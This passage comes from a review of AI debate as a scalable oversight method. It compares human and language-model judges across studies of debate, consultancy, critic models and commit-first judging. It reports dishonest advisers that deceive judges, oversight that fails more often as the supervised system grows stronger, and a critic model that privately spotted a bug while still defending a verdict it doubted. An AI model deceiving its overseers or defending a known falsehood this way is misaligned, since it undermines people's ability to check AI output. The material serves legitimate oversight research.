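| Opening excerpts and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| All excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| All excerpts, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference, and this remained true when a stricter scheme encouraged judges to abstain unless they were 75% sure.

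One question was about an alien ship that has captured human passengers. The correct answer was that the ship's main concern is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, while the false answer had it delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. The writer defending the false answer argued that masters who want their captives undamaged are probably bounty hunters. In the second round, the writer defending the correct answer quoted the ship's assurance that its masters only wish to question and examine the passengers. This counter-argument added evidence missing from the first round, but across all the questions, counter-arguments didn't make judges more accurate.

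A likely reason is that the judges already had most of the information they needed. With excerpts from both sides and several minutes with the story, they were right about 75% of the time without reading any arguments. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, since it had only 16 judges.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues, one of whom had worked on both earlier experiments, changed several things at once. They hid the story from the judge, let the judge ask questions, and let the debaters respond to each other for as long as the judge wanted. They recruited most of their participants from New York University's debate team. They kept only debate questions that needed more than one or two sentences of context, so that a single quotation would rarely settle the debate.

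| | One turn | Two turns | New York debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 crowd workers | 16 selected freelancers | 19 people who also debated |
| Access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per verdict | Quotations only |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Length | One argument per side | One counter-argument per side added | Judge decides, 2.7 rounds on average |
| Comparison | Excerpts without arguments | Excerpts without arguments | Consultancy |

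The judge could not see the story and depended on the debaters' verified quotations, which the software listed in story order. In one round, the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of an average-length story. Verification guarantees a quotation's wording but not its meaning in context. A debater could quote a character who is lying, or stop just before a sentence that changes the meaning. The opponent would then have to quote the missing context.

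The experiment produced 413 debates and consultancies, some with human debaters or advisers and some with GPT-4, which is now long out of date. All the judges were people.

| Protocol | Sessions | Accuracy | Rounds | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

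The 10-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy was barely statistically significant (Michael and colleagues report p = 0.04). Their calculation treats every session as independent, although the same judges and stories recur. The consultancies also began four months after the debates, with a somewhat different group of people. Michael and colleagues partly corrected for these problems, but a replication would be more convincing than the p-value.

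The judges' scores differ more than their accuracy does. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the average in every protocol except human debate. Part of the shortfall comes from the deduction for extra rounds, and part comes from overconfidence. In human consultancies, judges gained about 0.01 bits per round, or roughly 0.04 bits per session. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always stated 74% confidence would have gained 0.17 bits per session. The judges lost most of that by being too confident in wrong answers. In human debates, they gained about 0.24 bits per session, compared with 0.37 for a judge who is right 84% of the time and always states 84% confidence.

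These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has both sides' excerpts, while Michael and colleagues tested whether adding an opponent helps a judge who would otherwise hear from one adviser. An opponent contributes quotations as well as arguments. Nobody in the New York experiment judged from the two sides' quotations alone, so most of the opponent's benefit may have come from the quotations.

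With GPT-4, debate worked no better than consultancy. GPT-4 debaters repeated themselves (35% of the text they quoted had already appeared in the same debate), and judges rated them much worse than people at answering an opponent. GPT-4 was also bad at defending false answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the false answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the true one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to recognize. Human consultants who defended the false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues conclude that consultancy works less well as consultants become more skilled, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues later found the same pattern with language models as consultants.

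All these experiments used reading comprehension. *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem* describes a project with a harder task. People with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a function would produce while language models argued about it. The team dropped the project in that form after two pilots.

### Where verdicts go wrong

Michael and colleagues recorded the causes of each wrong verdict in human debates and consultancies. A verdict could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The numbers are also small, since the reported accuracies imply about 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies.

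| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | 52% | n/a |
| Honest side didn't present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| False answer appealed to the judge's intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |
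| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 8% | 13% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 4% | 8% |

In about half of the failed consultancies, the judge never saw the decisive evidence. In the Pashkov consultancy, for example, the adviser left out the planted invoice. Judges sometimes drew out such evidence with careful questions, but a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know what to ask.

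Honest debaters also sometimes overlooked evidence or didn't use it when it was needed. Michael and colleagues find this encouraging, since more skilled debaters should make this mistake less often. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and the researchers acknowledge that only further experiments can show which side would gain more.

In other debates, the judge saw the evidence but misread it or missed its importance. More skilled debaters could help by explaining the evidence more clearly, but they can't make a judge pay attention. Some judges also misread the question, which is a serious problem when two answers differ only slightly.

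About six of the wrong debate verdicts came after a single round, when the judge had seen only two opening statements, each written without seeing the other. This is much like the one-turn format that Parrish and colleagues had found unhelpful. Two more judges changed their minds and ended the debate immediately, so nobody could answer the argument that had changed them.

Judges also usually decided against any debater they caught in an obvious lie, although Michael and colleagues had asked them only to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. This is sensible if liars are usually defending the false answer, but it can lead to a wrong verdict when an honest debater misreads the story or a dishonest one persuades the judge that the other side has lied. In about two of the wrong verdicts, the judge had caught the debater with the correct answer saying something false.

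### Judges who already expect an answer to be right

The New York stories were fictional and unfamiliar, so judges had little reason to favour either answer. In 91% of the debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. But judges already have opinions on many questions that people might want AI systems to debate. Later experiments recruited judges with such opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), the judges held mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates about unfamiliar technologies raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

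A person supervising an AI system is also likely to believe it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how this belief affects people's judgment.

In the first of their experiments, 192 people each answered four hard two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, then discussed each question with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes, knowing that it was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

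People were right 55% of the time on their own. After the conversation, they were right 69% of the time without the arguments and 73% of the time with them. That difference could be due to chance. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied the model's direct answer.

Reading arguments for both sides did make people less deferential to the model. Participants who had read them typically multiplied their odds that the model's answer was right by 2.9 over the conversation, compared with 5 for those who had not. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance. However, their final probabilities were further from the truth, with an average Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 (lower is better).

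The second experiment gave people much more time and let them check outside sources. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, had 106 freelancers work through 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's written answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would again have scored 75%.

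Participants were supposed to be looking for errors in GPT-4's answers, but the research made them more confident in those answers on average, even when the answers were wrong. The research still had some value, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

Confidence can rise without bias, because a failed search for errors, like an opponent's silence, is some evidence that there are none. Suppose research finds a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding none then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so confidence should rise slightly for the 80% of wrong answers where the search finds nothing. For the other 20%, the odds should fall to a quarter of what they were. Averaged over all wrong answers, the log odds should fall, as they should for any search whose power the researcher estimates correctly.

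The participants' average log odds on wrong answers rose. Either they treated an unsuccessful search as better evidence than it was, or the sources they found were more misleading on these questions than they had reason to expect. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, so the second possibility can't be ruled out, but the participants' own explanations support the first. Several became more confident in a wrong answer because they found nothing that specifically contradicted it. One, who could not follow the legal material, leaned towards GPT-4's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

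That bet is reasonable on any single question, and it would have given participants a slightly better score than their research did. But a judge who always makes it is following the imaginary OpenTrust protocol, which involves no oversight.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that deference also partly explains a 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. In the transcripts, Recchia and colleagues found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they didn't consult the model at all, and were less accurate the longer the conversation lasted. Longer conversations may have been about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and copying the model when you don't. If a person knows 20% of the answers and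 the model is right about 75% of the rest, this strategy gives the right answer 80% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75) without anyone evaluating an argument. It stops beating the model alone once the model can answer every question the person can.

For this reason, Recchia and colleagues recommend using open consultancy, in which the AI chooses the answer it defends, as a baseline. When they published, they knew of no test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy. Their experiments included no debate with several turns, so they don't show that debate would fail. Recchia later studied free-form debate with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

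### Evidence, opposition and time

Sources help judges who can find the relevant parts. The excerpts in the one-turn experiment improved accuracy because people who knew the story had chosen them for both answers. Participants with access to the whole internet had to find the evidence themselves in fields they didn't know. GPT-4 provided a list of questions to guide them, but subject experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. GPT-4 had also produced those wrong answers, and an opponent would have had a stronger reason to suggest searches that exposed the errors.

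More quotation doesn't help if one side chooses all of it, because an adviser can present a false case using only genuine quotations. Human consultants in New York quoted about 1,600 characters per session, compared with about 980 for the two sides of a debate combined, but the consultants' judges were still less accurate.

Judges can sometimes find flaws in an argument without an opponent to point them out. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants reached the right answer 72 times when the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these cases, they caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the right answer by questioning it in several ways. In another 20, the model had given them the right answer during the conversation. Questioning can therefore expose a confused model, but a skilfully deceptive one would be less likely to contradict itself.

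Extra time made little difference unless judges learned something new from it. In trials for the one-turn experiment, judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and in the main experiment most finished before the 90-second limit. Consultancy judges in New York took more rounds than debate judges but were less accurate. Time matters more when an opponent has yet to reply, so Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first, and another whenever the judge changes sides.

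Judges' confidence is a better guide to their accuracy after a debate than after a consultancy, but it is still imperfect. The expected calibration error of the final verdicts was 0.11 in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both. When debate judges were at least 95% sure of their verdict, they were right 88% of the time.

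## How language models decide debates

Experiments with human judges are small. For example, Michael and colleagues collected only 413 sessions. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used models in every role and made about five million model calls to compare protocols on nine tasks. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. These judge models are all now long out of date.

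Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it beat having the judge answer the question directly only for some tasks and judges.

| Judge | Debate against a direct answer, article hidden | Debate against a direct answer, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

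GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges in the last column. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so its results don't show how a weaker judge performs, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments. The result for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence because it was one of many comparisons. On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article.

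Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that models are better at answering questions than at judging debates because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions. When they asked the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, accuracy stayed the same or fell. They guess that a weak judge that works through the problem alone then disregards debaters who reason better.

The value of an opponent was clearer when the debaters chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, where the adviser had no opponent, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

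Arnesen and colleagues studied which part of a debate helps the judge. They used 433 questions and hid the story from the judge, as in the New York experiments. Their judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts from earlier debates. Before this training, the model agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
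|---|---|
| One adviser's case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Both cases together, neither replying to the other | 75% |
| A debate with one rebuttal from each side | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between consultancy and debate therefore came from judges hearing both sides and comparing them directly. The other two points, about nine questions in 433, may not be due to rebuttal either. Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters against an opponent and the advisers without one, so the debaters may have made better opening arguments. Judges were also just as accurate when the debates stopped after the opening speeches.

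### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Elasky and colleagues asked when a critic helps a judge who can already see everything. They used 976 programming-contest problems, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a solver must infer a rule from example grids and reproduce the missing grid exactly. One model played both proposer and critic, and a smaller or older model judged the proposer's answer. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

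| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points |
| Grids | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points |
| Grids | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
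| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

For the first pairing, the gain was only 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Elasky and colleagues consider this lower figure more reliable, so they report gains of 7 to 16 points. The experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points in the last two pairings.

The results on the grid puzzles show what each speaker contributed. The percentages here are shares of all verdicts.

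| Judge | What it read | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Answer only | 13.3% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Answer and proposer's defence | 18.3% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Answer only | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Answer and proposer's defence | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Debate | 18.5% | 0.8% |

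The proposer's defence helped judges recognize correct answers that they couldn't have found themselves, but it also led them to accept more wrong ones. The critic reversed most of that increase without making the judges reject more correct answers. For Claude Opus 4.5, debate still led to slightly more false acceptances than reading the answer alone, so debate's advantage came entirely from recognizing more correct answers.

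A second independent adviser did not help in the same way. On the code problems, it raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717 for Qwen3.5-35B, a gain that could be due to chance, and lowered it from 0.694 to 0.638 for Qwen3-4B.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions are met. First, the critic must be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims rather than summarize them as testimony.

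The first condition compares two different models. In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage doesn't explain why only three gained from debate. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was hardly better than the lone judge (0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair) or slightly worse (gpt-oss). For the larger Qwen pair, the critic's macro-F1 was about 0.86, calculated from the published counts, while the lone judge scored 0.66. After a debate, the judge's score rose to 0.83, most of the way to the critic's.

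Elasky and colleagues tested the second condition by having Claude Opus review the judges' written verdicts. Opus counted a verdict as verified if the judge did its own work, such as tracing the program on an input or deriving a puzzle's rule. In the three pairings that gained, judges did this in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts reviewed, and in at least 91% when a critic had spoken. In the other two pairings, the rate was 61% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 53% with one. The weaker judges seem to have relied on the critic instead of checking.

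These rates cover only correct verdicts, and no person checked the reviewer's labels. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and in one pairing it assessed another Claude model and reported rates of 98% to 100%. The contrast between consultancy and debate is more convincing than the individual figures, because a steady bias in the reviewer can't easily explain why the same gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate.

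The second condition is harder to establish than the first. A judge who blindly copied a better critic would gain as much as one who checked, provided the critic was honest. Critics in this experiment could agree with the proposer, and they were told that both would win if the answer was correct and the critic said so. None was assigned to defend a false verdict. Checking should matter much more when a critic has a reason to mislead, but the experiment didn't test that.

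The results from five pairings also can't separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The three pairings that gained were the most capable, and in every pairing the two conditions either both held or both failed. On the code problems, the pairing that gained had both the strongest debater and the strongest judge, so either model's solving ability would have predicted the result as well as the proposed conditions do. Both grid pairings gained, so there is no failure on that task to compare them with. A meaningless measure would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two, and the researchers considered several measures. The conditions are a plausible hypothesis, but they need testing on pairings where only one holds.

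### Two judges at work

In one of the programming problems, the input is a number of points, n, and a target, s. The program must join the points into a tree whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. A point's subtree consists of the point and everything below it. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other points are directly below the root. The proposer's program rejected targets below n but not those between n and 2n − 2, so it would report that a tree exists for some impossible targets.

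When Qwen3.5-35B saw only the program, it traced the three sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. After a debate, it tried n = 3 and s = 3, which was not among the samples, and rejected the program. For that input, the program builds a tree whose subtree sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5 rather than 3.

Elasky and colleagues credit the critic's argument for this result, but the full transcript shows that the critic helped only by mistake. It had declared the program correct, but its first speech accidentally included its working notes. In them, it derived the bound of 2n − 1, realized the program might fail when n and s are both 2, and decided to keep defending its declared position because it had been instructed not to change sides. The proposer then urged the judge to disregard such "hypothetical boundary inputs". Although both debaters said the program worked,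 the judge tested whether it could fail, which makes this a good example of checking.

The other problem is to find the minimum number of grid points that must be blocked so that no path of unit steps leads from inside a circle of radius n to outside it. The sample answers are 4, 8 and 16 for radii of 1, 2 and 3. The proposer's program rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies by four. This fits all three samples, but for n = 4 the program prints 16 and the correct answer is 20.

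The critic, gpt-oss-120B, correctly said that the program was wrong, but gave a false reason. It claimed that the program printed 4n, and it endorsed the formula the program actually used. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, noticed that the critic had misread the code, then made a table comparing the program's output with the "expected" output. For n = 10, both columns showed 64, but the correct answer is 56. The problem statement gives no answer for n = 10, and the judge had calculated the expected value with the proposer's own formula. The two values were therefore bound to match, and the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

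The judge was right to dismiss the counterexample n = 0, because the program it was shown handles that case correctly, although Elasky and colleagues present this as a judge ignoring a valid counterexample. The judge's mistake was that it checked the code against the proposer's formula but didn't check the formula against the problem. A careful judge would have found fault with both debaters. The critic reached the correct verdict, but its argument gave the judge no usable evidence.

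On the grid puzzles, the judge made the same mistake in at least 89% of the false acceptances reviewed. It adopted the proposer's rule and checked only whether the answer followed it. A critic can help by offering a competing rule, because the judge then has to go back to the original examples to choose between the two rules.

### Judges who check badly

Telling a judge to check doesn't guarantee that it will check well. The judges' original instructions warned that the proposer's defence might be biased and required them to trace the program themselves. Elasky and colleagues removed these and related instructions for the larger Qwen pair, and also tried a judge as strong as the debaters.

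| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Simpler instructions or a stronger judge raised consultancy scores but barely changed debate scores. Much of the original 14-point gain therefore reflected how badly the smaller judge did without a critic. In debates where the judge overruled two debaters who agreed, the researchers found that it tended to invent counterexamples. In one, it rejected a correct program because a line would supposedly overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above prevented that.

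Simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in debate from 0.787 to 0.732, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts in an unreadable format. A prompt that helps one model judge can harm another, so experimenters need to retest the prompt when they change the judge.

### What rebuttals added

In the three pairings that improved, adding rebuttals left the judges' verdicts unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases and did not significantly change macro-F1. Essentially all the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment. For the larger Qwen pair, stopping after that assessment cut the estimated cost per problem from about 6 cents to 2 cents.

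Adding rebuttals changed Qwen3-4B's decisions but did not improve its macro-F1. The rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections.

This agrees with earlier results from Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, who found no significant difference between one round and three, and from Arnesen and colleagues, who found that judges did as well without rebuttals. Human judges may be different, since some in New York judged wrongly because they stopped after one round. The model results also come mostly from debaters who had little or no training in rebuttal. A debater who expects a reply may choose a more defensible opening, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

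### Solving the task before judging it

Another way to stop a judge from adopting the proposer's frame is to make it answer the question first. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, studies a protocol in which the judge writes its own solution, then sees the candidate answer and accepts it only if the two match. In an experiment by Zhou that Gozel cites, a judge that could see the candidate answer while reasoning accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Committing to its own answer first reduced this to 1.2%.

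Gozel tested the protocol on four small programming tasks, with no debaters. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 candidate programs per run in batches, and the two highest-scoring programs from each batch seeded the next. Half the score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel then counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge that solved the task first, two runs |
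|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the other two tasks, the candidates were correct from the start, so no judge could be fooled.

In the interval task, the winning program wrongly merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. The ordinary judge found the line responsible, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Like the judge of the blocked-points problem, it had checked the program against a mistaken idea of what the program should do.

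Having the judge solve the task first removed this problem on the interval task, where the judge's logged solution was correct. On the duration task, the judge's solution wrongly accepted badly formed input, so the protocol rewarded candidates that made the same mistake. In one run, the evaluator gave the final batch a score of 0.99, but the batch scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's own solution.

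In a separate test, Gozel asked each judge to solve each task three times. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once and the duration task never. The perfect result on the interval task may have involved some luck, since a different attempt could have committed the judge to a wrong solution. A stronger model is not necessarily a better judge of a particular task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task all three times and, as an ordinary judge, was fooled by only 4 of 96 candidates.

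The study is small, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. But whatever the exact numbers, a judge that accepts only answers matching its own can't be more accurate than its knowledge allows. If Gemini 3 Flash had accepted only grids identical to its own, it would have rejected a correct answer on at least half of the puzzles, because its proposer's solve rate was 50 percentage points higher than its own. In debate, it was wrong on 8.3%. Solving the task first is a useful protection when the judge can do the task, but debate is meant for tasks the judge can't do.

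### When the debaters keep improving

A judge that is reliable with one debater may fail with a stronger one. Better models write answers that are harder to criticize, but they are also better critics, so it is unclear from theory alone which effect will dominate.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested oversight in four games that each set a weaker overseer against a stronger system: debate, the deception game Mafia, hiding a backdoor in code, and a war game. It also studied *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then helps supervise a stronger one still. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, oversight succeeded most often in debate at a given gap in Elo ratings, but in every game it became less likely to succeed as the supervised system grew stronger.

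Small failure rates also accumulate. If each of four steps in a chain independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 66% of the time. The result supports choosing debate over the other three games for oversight, but it doesn't show that any particular judge can keep up with future debaters.

### Testing a judge on the task

Before using a model judge, an experimenter needs a sample of questions from the intended task with reliable answers. In earlier experiments by Elasky and colleagues on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of programs labeled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced the increase to faulty tasks, and an automated review found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series that included both the first and last date, but its test expected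 one day fewer. A judge who correctly accepted a program that followed the description would therefore be marked wrong.

With accurate labels, the experimenter can compare the accuracy of the judge alone, the critic alone, and the judge after reading the critic's argument, all on the same answers. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge alone, there is little reason to expect debate to help. False acceptances and false rejections need separate scores, because a proposer's defence can reduce one while increasing the other. The sample must also be fairly large. With 120 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for the Gemini pairing's 14-point gain was 6 to 23 points. With 976 programming problems, the interval for the larger Qwen pair's gain was narrower, at 11 to 18 points.

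An experimenter can't tell from these scores whether the judge checks the critic or copies it, but could find out by planting false objections to correct answers and false endorsements of wrong ones. A judge that copies the critic will fail on both. False objections are a realistic test for code, where critics rejected correct programs in 3% to 11% of debates, usually because they traced the code incorrectly. On the grid puzzles, critics rejected correct answers in less than 2% of debates.

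Experimenters can find where a judge's own misconceptions might affect its verdicts by asking it to solve some of the questions, several times each. Twelve such attempts with the larger judge cost Gozel only about 15 pence. A judge that fails can still judge well, as Gemini 3 Flash did in grid debates despite solving few of the puzzles, but experimenters shouldn't rely on its own answers to the questions. They should also vary the wording of the instructions and the order of the arguments, and repeat the tests whenever a new model takes any of the roles.

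These tests all need known answers, which are scarce for the tasks where debate would be most useful, such as assessing a research proposal. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could point out hidden assumptions or flaws in an experiment's design for the judge to check, but they have not tested this. A judge's success on contest programs is weak evidence that it could check such objections, because tracing code or comparing grids wouldn't settle them.

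## Human and model judges compared on the same debates

Tests with known answers can show how accurate a model judge is, but not whether it judges as a person would. When researchers use a model in place of people, they rely on at least one of four assumptions.

A model judge can match human judges in four ways. The first is *equal accuracy*, meaning that the model is right as often as people are. This is enough if the verdicts will serve only as labels. The second is *agreement on individual debates*, meaning that the model gives the verdict a person would give on each transcript. Irving and colleagues need this for their proposal to train debaters against a predicted human verdict. The third is *the same ranking of protocols*, meaning that whichever protocol makes people more accurate also makes the model more accurate. Researchers who want to know whether debate works better than consultancy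 need only this. The fourth is *the same response to stronger debaters*, meaning that better arguments raise accuracy for both kinds of judge or lower it for both. Anyone predicting how debate will work with future systems also needs this.

Evidence that human and model judges match in one of these ways is often no evidence that they match in the others. Two equally accurate judges can often disagree if they make different mistakes. A model that is 12 points less accurate than people under every protocol still ranks the protocols in the same order. Two judges who agree when judging today's debaters may disagree when judging better ones, if stronger arguments help one judge see the truth but overwhelm the other.

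### A test of agreement on individual verdicts

A model can't match every person's verdicts, because people who read the same debate often disagree. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) therefore test whether a model agrees with a group of people about as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items.

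The experimenter removes one person, $j$, from the group. For each item, the experimenter finds the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as person $j$. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the proportion of items on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and $\rho_j^h$ the proportion on which the person's share is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both. The model wins against person $j$ if a significance test supports

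$$\rho_j^f>\rho_j^h-\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. The experimenter repeats this for each person, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the model as a replacement if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and a model judge 100 debates, and the experimenter removes Ana. The model and Ana give the same verdict on 70 debates, which count as ties. On the other 30, Ben and Cleo both side with the model 12 times, both side with Ana 10 times, and split 8 times. The model's proportion is then 0.90 and Ana's is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.1, the model wins (p is about 0.006). With no allowance, it doesn't win, because a lead of two debates could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.34). The allowance also lets a model pass when it agrees with the group slightly less often than a person does.

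Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some style of prompt. They assume that the true answers are unavailable and use the group's answers instead, so the test doesn't measure accuracy. As with ratings of arguments, a model that makes the same mistakes as people is more likely to pass than one that avoids them.

The test is also hard to apply to debates, because reading one takes several minutes and most experiments collect only one or two verdicts on each. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to data in which different people judged different items. For each item, the experimenter draws a few human verdicts at random, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement in the mixed group is meaningfully lower than in the all-human group. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the outcome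 depended mainly on the task, so a model that agrees with people about argument quality may not agree with them about who is right in a debate.

### Debates about a hidden story

The best-known comparison of human and model judges is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran debates about stories that the judge could not read, as in the New York experiments, but the debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and software checked the quotations. Each transcript was limited to 900 words in both debate and consultancy.

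| What the judge had | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People were more accurate than the models in every row. Some of the gap may come from how Khan, Hughes and colleagues chose and trained the people. They recruited 30, trained them over several weeks, and kept the 21 who agreed best with each other and gave the best explanations. The models had no comparable training, although the researchers refined the prompts.

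The protocols ranked in the same order for human and model judges, and debate raised accuracy by 28 points over no help for both. But debate's lead over consultancy was 10 points for people and 22 for models. A researcher who used only model judges would have correctly identified the better protocol but greatly overestimated how much an opposing debater helps people judge.

The ranking did not hold for every variation. Human judges' accuracy stayed the same when they could question the debaters between rounds, but model judges' accuracy fell when they read debates with such questions. The comparison isn't exact, because another model asked the questions in the debates that the model judges read.

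Human judges were underconfident after debates, while GPT-4 Turbo was consistently overconfident on the same transcripts. Keeping only the debates in which the human judge was at least 75% confident left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the verdicts on those were right. The same cut-off would give less reliable verdicts from an overconfident model.

### Stronger debaters

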